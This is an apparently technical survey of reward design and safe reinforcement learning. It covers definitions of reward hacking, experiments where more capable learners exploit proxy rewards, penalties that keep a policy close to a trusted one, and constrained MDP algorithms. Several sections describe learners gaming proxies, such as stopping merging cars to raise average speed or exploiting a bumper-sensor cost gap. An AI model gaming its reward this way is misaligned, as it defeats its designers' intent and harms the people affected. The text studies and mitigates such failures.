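All eight author teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues used trial and error. They wrote a reward as a weighted sum, trained a learner, looked at its behaviour, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. This probably helps explain why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward.

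Trial and error removes only the faults that appear in the designer's own tests. A reward that works with one algorithm and a short training run may fail with another algorithm or after longer training. The designer can also mistake a change that helps this particular learner for a better description of the task. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when the designer revises their view of what the task requires after watching the learner.

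In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) then studied them in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computational experiments confirmed that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings, and they observed similar overfitting among experts at work. The experts also tended to judge how good each state and action was on its own, although a learner maximises the total reward over a whole run.

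### Two definitions of reward hacking

In research on reward hacking, the reward that the designer writes is called the proxy, and the reward that would express what the designer wants is called the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. A proxy $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

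$$J(\pi,\tilde R) < J(\pi',\tilde R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R) > J(\pi',R).$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two fixed choices of rooms in opposite orders. They can do so if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

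Skalse and colleagues prove that when every stochastic policy is allowed, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. This remains true when only policies with nearly the best possible proxy return are considered. If the set of policies is finite, an unhackable proxy that does neither always exists, but the designer may have no way of finding it.

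Nearly every practical reward is hackable by this standard, so the definition does little to identify the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict because it counts policies that a learner is very unlikely to find. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start instead from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, a designer might reward average traffic speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. A learner can then raise the average speed by stopping cars on the slip road, so that their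 drivers never arrive.

This definition matches ordinary usage better, because it excludes absurd proxies and sets a threshold for failure. It also makes the result depend on the choice of base policy, so with a poor enough one, even bad behaviour would not count as hacking.

### When more capable learners do worse

The traffic example comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and paired each proxy with a true reward that they hid from the learner. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the learner became more capable, and with four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain network size.

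In the traffic task, a learner controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. The true reward depends on commute times, and the proxy is average speed. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars instead. The many cars already on the highway then went faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute became longer because the stopped cars were stuck.

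In the epidemic task, the proxy reward left out the political damage restrictions cause. The larger network imposed restrictions early, while few people were visibly ill, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward, which penalizes the political damage from acting before the public sees a reason.

The insulin result is more debatable. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many doctors would call this an improvement, so it counts as a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost.

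Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and longer training lowered it in the Atari game after an initial improvement. With four of the proxies, though, greater capability caused no such decline. The experiments used small networks in simulators, so the sizes at which behaviour changed are weak evidence of where it would change in other systems.

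Pan and colleagues found that hacking happened even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so a high correlation in early tests is not enough to show that a reward is safe. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

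### Staying close to a known policy

A designer can use the trusted policy during training too, by penalising the learner for moving away from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for one such penalty. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, $r$ the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under it, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward under it. With returns scaled to averages per step,

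$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the new policy stays entirely within situations that made up a tenth of the base policy's time, in the same relative proportions as before, then $\chi^2 = 9$. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy return must then rise by more than 1.8 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If those situations made up only a hundredth of the base policy's time, the required rise is about 6 standard deviations. The bound guarantees nothing for a policy that reaches situations the base policy never visits.

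Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, but in the insulin task they swapped the roles, so health was the true reward and the proxy favoured saving money. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
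| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with penalty for different actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with penalty for different visits ($\chi^2$) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks. Penalising visits to different states prevented this and achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic task. Penalising different actions, as is usual when training language models, worked in traffic but made little difference in the other two. In insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step change the actions only a little, but over time they can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

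The results in the table use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to estimate that strength. The guarantee concerns average reward, so it does not rule out a rare accident. It is also useful only if the designer already has an acceptable base policy.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a controller treat its written reward as evidence of what the designers want, rather than take it literally. Designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weaker evidence elsewhere. The controller uses the written reward and the training environment to infer which rewards the designers might plausibly have intended. In a new environment, it plans cautiously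 with respect to all of them.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer tested only on dry roads and never mentioned ice. A true reward with no penalty for ice and one with a heavy penalty would both explain what the designer wrote. A planner that takes the written reward literally drives across the ice because that reward contains no penalty, whereas a cautious planner goes around it. Such caution protects against omissions the designer had no reason to notice, but it relies on the written reward working well in the training environment. Most of the driving rewards in the 2021 audit ranked a simple pair of runs wrongly even in their own tasks.

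Designers can also look for such omissions before deployment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses test environments to help designers revise a reward. In experiments with a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. In one useful test, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles, even though the scene looked easy.

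### Learning or repairing a reward from comparisons

Another approach is to show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. The usual model assumes that a person prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}}.$$

If two behaviours have equal returns, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is one half. If one return is higher by 2, the probability that the person prefers that behaviour is 88 per cent. The learning algorithm adjusts the reward until these predictions match people's answers as closely as possible. People don't have to assign a number to a crash, but they may have to judge a great many pairs.

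Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to reduce this effort by starting from a hand-written proxy and learning only a correction to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between its runs and those of a reference policy. It is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the proxy ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy is wrong, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high. Both tendencies are weakened over time in case these assumptions are wrong.

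Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, on the benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, and that it needed substantially fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from the formula above rather than from people, whose answers may be less consistent. The method finds faults by training a policy on the faulty reward and running it. For a car, that means training and running the policy in a simulator.

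A learned reward needs testing as much as a hand-written one. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to verify it fully without already knowing the true reward, but their checks still apply. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the preference check into a score that measures how well a reward's ranking of sets of runs agrees with a person's. The score is only reliable if the person's stated preferences are accurate.

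### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward as program code. In Eureka (2023), a language model generates several reward functions, a learner trains on each, and the model revises the most successful ones using the results. DrEureka (2024) extends this to controllers that are transferred from a simulator to a real robot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites later systems, including RF-Agent, in which a language-model agent searches a tree of candidate rewards, and REvolve, which evolves rewards using human feedback.

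These systems automate the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found among human designers, and they can try many more candidate rewards. This saves labour but doesn't remove the risk of overfitting to one learner or simulator. The search also chooses between candidates using some measure of success, which is itself a proxy. If that measure counts completed deliveries and ignores near misses, the search may select a reward that leads to many near misses. Because the result is readable code, the designer can still calculate the reward it gives for a crash, a parked car and a completed trip before using it on a real robot.

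## Safety as a penalty and safety as a constraint

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever one occurs. On each of the delivery robot's trips, the fast route earns 9.8 on average, with a crash probability of 0.02, and the slow route earns 6 with no risk of a crash. With a crash penalty of $K$, the fast route is worth $9.8 - 0.02K$, so the two routes are worth the same when $K$ is 190.

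The planner takes the fast route on every trip when the penalty is below 190 and never takes it when the penalty is above 190. A penalty of 189 therefore leads to as many crashes as no penalty, and a penalty of 191 leads to none. A designer who would accept one crash in 200 trips can't reliably get that rate by adjusting the penalty.

### A budget for crashes

A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps crashes out of the reward. Each step produces a reward $r(s,a)$ and a separate cost $c(s,a)$, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for the cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost under policy $\pi$, the problem is

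$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose each crash has a cost of 1 and the designer allows an expected cost of 0.005 per trip, or one crash in 200 trips. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $0.02p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips and earns an average of $0.25 \times 9.8 + 0.75 \times 6 = 6.95$ per trip, not counting any penalty. Always taking the fast route would have four times the allowed expected cost, and always taking the slow one would earn 0.95 less per trip.

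### The Lagrange multiplier

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the budget back into a penalty, with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, and it appears in the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. Maximising the Lagrangian therefore amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda c$. For the robot, the Lagrangian is

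$$L(p,\lambda) = 6 + 0.005\lambda + p\,(3.8 - 0.02\lambda).$$

Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value that any policy reaches when the penalty weight is $\lambda$. It is never lower than the best reward within the budget, because the penalty term never reduces the value of a policy within the budget. At a weight of 100, $g$ is 8.3, and at 300 it is 7.5. Its minimum is 6.95, at a weight of 190, which equals the best reward within the budget. This equality is called strong duality.

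The multiplier also measures how much reward a slightly larger budget would bring. If the designer raises the budget from 0.005 to 0.006, the robot can take the fast route on 30 per cent of trips and earn 0.19 more per trip, which is 190 times the increase in the budget.

At $\lambda = 190$, however, the factor $3.8 - 0.02\lambda$ is zero, so every policy scores 6.95, whatever the value of $p$. Even with the correct $\lambda$, a planner may therefore return a policy that exceeds the budget instead of the mixture with 25 per cent fast trips. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well on average, but only the even mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, 25 per cent is the only share of fast trips that remains best if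 $\lambda$ can change in response.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without any crashes. A robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin at every choice is optimal, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. Now the designer replaces the time requirements with a reward of 1 for time at the base and a fixed weight for time at each site. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If either weight is above 1, the robot stays forever at the site with the larger weight. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies earn the same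 reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, at the right multiplier, every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes the penalized reward, though other policies may maximize it too. If only one policy maximizes it, that policy solves the constrained problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a wider class of problems that cannot be formulated with a fixed reward for each state and action. An algorithm can overcome this limitation by changing the multiplier as it runs, so that the robot switches between policies and meets the constraint on average.

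### A linear programme over frequencies

With a known model and a manageable number of states, a planner can find the right mixture directly. Instead of choosing action probabilities, it chooses how often each action occurs in each state. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\rho(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. The planner solves

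$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The last line requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Everything in the problem is linear in $x$, so standard software can solve it. As *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, the planner then obtains the policy by dividing each frequency by the total for its state:

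$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

In states with a total of zero, which the policy never reaches, any action will do.

If the robot makes repeated trips with a discount factor of 0.99, the frequencies of the two routes add up to 100, and a budget of 0.005 per trip becomes a total of 0.5. The solution is 25 fast trips and 75 slow ones, with a return of 695. Dividing the frequencies by 100 gives back the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75.

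The linear programme also shows how much randomness an optimal policy needs. Apart from the requirement that frequencies can't be negative, it has one flow equation for each state the policy visits and one inequality for each budget. Some optimal solution has no more non-zero frequencies than there are of these constraints. Every visited state needs at least one action, so each budget adds at most one more. With a single budget, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) associates randomised policies with having several constraints, but the robot needs a randomised policy even with a single budget.

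Strong duality follows from the same change of variables. Return and cost are linear in the frequencies, although they are generally complicated functions of the action probabilities, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies matches the frequencies of some policy. For finite problems, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) derives strong duality in a few lines from linear-programming duality. The proof assumes that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget, as always taking the slow route does. This policy also bounds the optimal multiplier. Its Lagrangian is $6 + 0.005\lambda$, which can't exceed 6.95 at the optimal $\lambda$, so the optimal $\lambda$ is at most 190.

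*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extends strong duality to continuous states and actions, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. It also shows that the result nearly holds for neural networks that can approximate any policy closely. If the network's action probabilities have a total error of at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the discounted state-action frequencies, scaled to add up to 1, have a total error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is $100\epsilon$.

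The best constrained policy can depend on where runs start, whereas an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every state. Suppose half of all trips start from a second depot that has only a safe road. The average crash probability across all trips is then $0.5 \times 0.02p$, so the same budget allows the robot to take the fast route on half its trips from the original depot. Customers of that depot face twice the crash risk, although the budget has not changed.

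### What the budget bounds

An expected budget limits the average cost over runs, so it can permit a rare run with a very high cost. Suppose a policy has a total cost of 0 in 99 per cent of runs and 100 in the remaining 1 per cent. Its expected cost is 1, so it meets an expected budget of 1. A policy with a cost of 1 in every run meets the same budget. The table compares the two policies under other requirements.

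| Requirement | 0 in 99% of runs, 100 in 1% | 1 in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 1 | 1, meets it | 1, meets it |
| At most a 1% chance of any cost | 1%, meets it | 100%, fails |
| Cost of at most 1 with probability 1 | 99%, fails | 100%, meets it |
| Average cost of at most 1 in the worst 5% of runs | 20, fails | 1, meets it |
| Cost of at most 1 in the worst possible run | 100, fails | 1, meets it |

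A cap on the chance of any violation suits cases where the first violation is a disaster, such as a crash that destroys the only robot. The cap ignores severity, so the policy with a small cost in every run fails it. If the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time, its crash probability is 0.5 per cent on each trip but 39 per cent over a hundred trips. A designer therefore has to specify the length of the run along with the probability.

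Almost-sure safety requires total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1. If the budget allows one crash per run, the robot can take the fast route until it crashes and the slow route from then on. The designer can also limit the cost at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention torque limits for robot arms, where exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. For a total cost $C$, it equals

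$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example with $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is at $\eta = 0$, which gives a CVaR of $1/0.05 = 20$. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the expected cost, and with $\alpha = 0.01$, CVaR is 100. So $\alpha$ sets how much weight the controller gives to rare disasters, though a disaster much rarer than $\alpha$ has little effect on CVaR.

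A worst-case requirement applies to every possible run, so it treats a crash probability of one in a billion the same as one in fifty. If every route carries some danger, the requirement may rule out every policy. Robust formulations usually take the worst case over possible models instead of possible runs. Suppose the engineers know only that the fast route's crash probability lies between 0.02 and 0.04. To keep the expected cost within 0.005 for every value in that range, the robot can take the fast route on at most 12.5 per cent of its trips. This protects against a wrong estimate of the crash probability, but it still limits only the average cost.

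Discounting can weaken a budget too, because a crash late in the run then uses up very little of it. The designer can discount cost and reward at different rates, but the two can then no longer be combined into a single penalised reward with one discount factor.

### Converting one requirement into another

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and proves how they are related. The table gives the main conversions.

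| Original requirement | New requirement | How the conversion works |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected visits to unsafe states | Limit on expected total cost | Each visit has a cost of 1 |
| Limit on expected total cost | Limit on expected cost at each step | The limit is the expected budget left |
| Limit on the chance of any unsafe visit | Limit on expected unsafe visits, without discounting | The new requirement is at least as strict |
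| Total cost within budget with probability 1 | Cost within a changing limit at each step with probability 1 | The limit is the budget left in that run |
| Cost within a constant limit at each step with probability 1 | Cost within a changing limit at each step with probability 1 | The changing limit stays constant |

Two of these conversions rely on a running account of the budget. If $\eta_h$ is what remains before step $h$, then

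$$\eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma_c}, \qquad \eta_0 = d,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. As long as costs are never negative, keeping the total within the budget is the same as never spending more than what remains. For almost-sure safety, the controller can add $\eta_h$ to the state and check it before each action.

The conversion for expected cost has limited use because the limits at each step depend on the policy. Suppose the total budget is 1 over two steps. One policy may have a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another the reverse. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, but they would also allow a policy with a total cost of 2.

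The chance of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations. Suppose a designer allows at most a 10 per cent chance of any crash in a hundred trips. Limiting the expected number of crashes to 0.1 is enough to guarantee this, and it allows the robot to take the fast route on 5 per cent of trips. Limiting the chance directly would allow about 5.3 per cent, so the limit on expected crashes is only slightly stricter. The difference is much larger when violations come in clusters. If a robot enters a danger zone in 1 per cent of runs and then stays there for 100 steps, its chance of any violation is only 1 per cent, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, ten times a limit of 0.1.

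These conversions do not cover CVaR or worst-case requirements, but a controller can handle both with penalties if its state includes the cost so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises runs that exceed a limit. Depending on the form of the penalty, the result is equivalent to a constraint on CVaR or on value at risk, which here caps the probability of exceeding the limit. An infinite penalty gives the worst-case problem. Penalties can therefore express more than the robot example suggests, if they apply to a run's accumulated cost and not just to single events.

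### Arguments for and against a separate cost

The main argument for a separate cost is that people can state a budget and check it without knowing anything about the reward. A city council could allow one crash in 200 trips and then count the crashes. A penalty of 200 has no comparable meaning, because its effect depends on the rest of the task. In the table, the designer changes one feature of the delivery task at a time, and the planner solves the task again after each change.

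| Change | Penalty at which the route switches | Fixed penalty of 200 | Budget of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | Always slow | 25% fast |
| A fast delivery earns 20 | 680 | Always fast, 2% crashes | 25% fast |
| The fast route's crash probability is 0.01 | 390 | Always fast, 1% crashes | 50% fast |
| The slow route earns 8 | 90 | Always slow | 25% fast |

With the fixed penalty, a higher price for fast deliveries is enough to take the robot from no crashes to one in 50 trips, whereas the budget keeps the limit on crashes where the designer set it. Paternain and colleagues point out that penalties and budgets express the same trade-offs, but that the relationship between them is not straightforward and a budget is often considerably simpler to specify. They add that tuning the weights by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. Some budgets can't be expressed as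 a single reward, as with the coin toss that violated the independence axiom.

Checking a small budget takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that the crash rate is at most one in 200, the owner needs about 600 trips in a row without a crash. For a rate of one in a million, the owner needs about three million.

A separate cost can also be misspecified. If the robot's cost counts only impacts that a bumper sensor detects, driving so close that pedestrians have to jump aside adds nothing to the cost. A controller can exploit such gaps just as it would gaps in a reward, and an independent check of the budget won't reveal the problem if it relies on the same sensor.

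Someone also has to choose the budget, and the choice implies a trade-off between reward and crashes. At 0.005, the robot gives up 190 in reward per crash avoided. If a fast delivery earns 20, it gives up 680, although a crash does no more harm than before. To an economist this looks inconsistent, because the value of avoiding a crash shouldn't depend on what deliveries earn. Suppose a crash harms nobody and costs the owner the equivalent of 100 in repairs. Always taking the fast route is then worth $9.8 - 2 = 7.8$ per trip after repairs, while the policy that meets the budget is worth only 6.45, so the budget makes the owner worse off without making anyone else safer.

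A budget also gives the controller no reason to be safer than the limit. If two policies earn the same reward and have expected costs of 0.004 and zero, a constrained planner treats them as equally good. Adding a small penalty on cost would break the tie. If even the slow route had a crash probability of 0.006, no policy would meet the budget of 0.005. It would help the designer to learn this before deployment, but a controller already on the road would still have to choose an action.

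The choice between a penalty and a constraint depends mostly on whether the designer accepts an exchange rate between harm and performance. Repair bills, energy use and wear usually have a market price, and a penalty at that price is better than an arbitrary budget. When people could die, the limit often comes from a law or a safety standard, and the designer has no authority to trade it against faster deliveries. In that case, a budget describes the problem more faithfully. The designer should still check the multiplier, since an unexpectedly low or high value may mean that the budget is wrong.

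### Randomising over danger

The policy that takes the fast route a quarter of the time has a crash probability of 0.005 before it picks a route. Once it picks the fast route, the probability is 0.02, so anyone along that road faces four times the stated limit. If the designer wants the limit to hold for each trip after the route is chosen, the robot cannot take the fast route and earns 6.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns that randomising is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. An engineer who stores the random numbers can reproduce a decision exactly, but this doesn't give an injured person a good reason why the robot took the dangerous road that day.

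The post shows that the best deterministic policy within the constraints can be worse than the best randomised one by as much as the whole gap between the best and worst policies. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The proof turns a map of junctions into an MDP and sets constraints that a deterministic policy can meet only by visiting every junction exactly once before returning to the start. Finding such a route is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic NP-hard problem. If the policy may randomise, the planner can use the linear programme instead.

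Sometimes the controller doesn't need the coin. The robot could take the fast route on every fourth trip, which needs only a trip counter in the state. This schedule makes the robot more predictable but no safer, because the average crash rate and the danger on each fast trip stay the same. In problems with continuous states and actions, *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves strong duality for deterministic policies under certain conditions. A physical controller may also have intermediate options. If driving the fast route at a lower speed earned 8 with a crash probability of 0.005, it would beat the random mixture and keep every trip within the limit.

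If an intermediate option exists, the designer should use it. Otherwise, randomising is easiest to justify when the harm is minor, such as damage to the owner's own robots, and the owner cares only about the total. When other people bear the risk, randomising may spread it more evenly than always exposing the same people, but a trip can still be unacceptably dangerous. The designer then needs to limit the risk of each trip as well as the average risk.

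## Algorithms that learn under constraints, and how well they keep them

When the model is known, linear programming can find the best policy within a cost budget. A reinforcement learner starts without a model, so it has to estimate costs, such as how often an action leads to a crash, from its own trials while it improves the policy. Most constrained learning algorithms either adjust a Lagrange multiplier as they learn or restrict each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget.

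### Learning the multiplier

The Lagrangian method works in rounds. In each round, the learner first improves its policy a little on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, treating the multiplier $\lambda$ as fixed. It then runs the new policy to get a measured cost $\hat J_c$, and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(\hat J_c - d)\}.$$

The multiplier rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget $d$ and falls when the cost is below it, and the step size $\beta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. The best-known version is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. It improves the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small.

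The delivery robot shows how this can go wrong. Its budget is 0.005 crashes per trip, and the best policy takes the fast route on 25 per cent of trips, with a multiplier of 190. Suppose $\beta$ is 2,000 and the robot starts with half its trips on the fast route and a multiplier of zero. In each round, the share of fast trips changes by 0.05 times its gradient, $3.8 - 0.02\lambda$.

| Round | Share of fast trips | Crashes per 1,000 trips | Multiplier after the round |
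|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 13.8 | 18 |
| 7 | 100% | 20 | 192 |
| 15 | 29% | 5.8 | 340 |
| 17 | 0% | 0 | 326 |
| 31 | 0% | 0 | 186 |
| 39 | 25% | 5.1 | 140 |
| 47 | 50% | 10 | 197 |

The multiplier passes its correct value in round 7 but keeps rising because the robot is then taking the fast route on every trip. By the time the crash rate is close to the budget, the multiplier has reached 340, which makes the robot stop using the fast route for 15 rounds while the multiplier falls. The share of fast trips then swings between about 0 and 50 per cent every 31 rounds and never settles. Its average of 25 per cent meets the budget, but the final policy may crash twice as often as the budget allows.

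The example also shows how many crashes the learner needs before the multiplier reaches 190. The multiplier starts at zero and rises only when the cost is over budget. With $\beta = 2000$, the excess has to add up to $190/2000 = 0.095$ crashes per trip. With 1,000 trips in each round, that is 95 crashes more than the budget allows. A larger $\beta$ would reduce this number, but the multiplier would then react more strongly to chance variation in the measured cost.

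### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as the output of a PID controller, the kind that engineers use to regulate temperature or speed. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. If $e_k$ is the measured cost minus the budget in round $k$, a simple version is

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big\{0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big\}.$$

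The ordinary Lagrangian method has only the integral term, which adds up past errors and therefore reacts late. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds to rising costs, even before they exceed the budget.

If the robot keeps its integral gain of 2,000 and adds a proportional gain of 20,000, the multiplier rises to 194 after the first round instead of 18. The share of fast trips peaks at 69 per cent, falls to 45 per cent by round 10 and 30 per cent by round 20, and settles at 25 per cent without dropping below it. PID control removes the swings, but the robot exceeds its crash budget throughout the decline. The integral term still has to reach the correct multiplier, 190, by accumulating excess crashes, so the robot still has 95 crashes too many.

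### Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep every policy within the cost limit throughout training. Their example is an industrial robot arm that could injure people nearby while it learns to assemble a product. Their algorithm, CPO, predicts the cost of each new policy before running it and rejects any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit.

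The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which is how much more cost to expect after action $a$ in state $s$ than after the current policy's usual choice. For a current policy $\pi_k$ and a candidate $\pi$, CPO requires

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

The states in this formula come from the current policy and the actions from the new one, so the learner can estimate the cost from data it already has. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the prediction has the same value and gradient as the true cost at the current policy. The prediction becomes less reliable as the new policy starts to visit different states. CPO therefore searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most $\delta$ on average. The difference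 is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities.

Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network with thousands of parameters. *TRC* (2023) describes the usual shortcut, which replaces the reward and the cost by straight-line approximations and the divergence by a quadratic one. For a parameter change $\Delta$, the learner solves

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_c + b^\top \Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta,$$

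where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the parameters.

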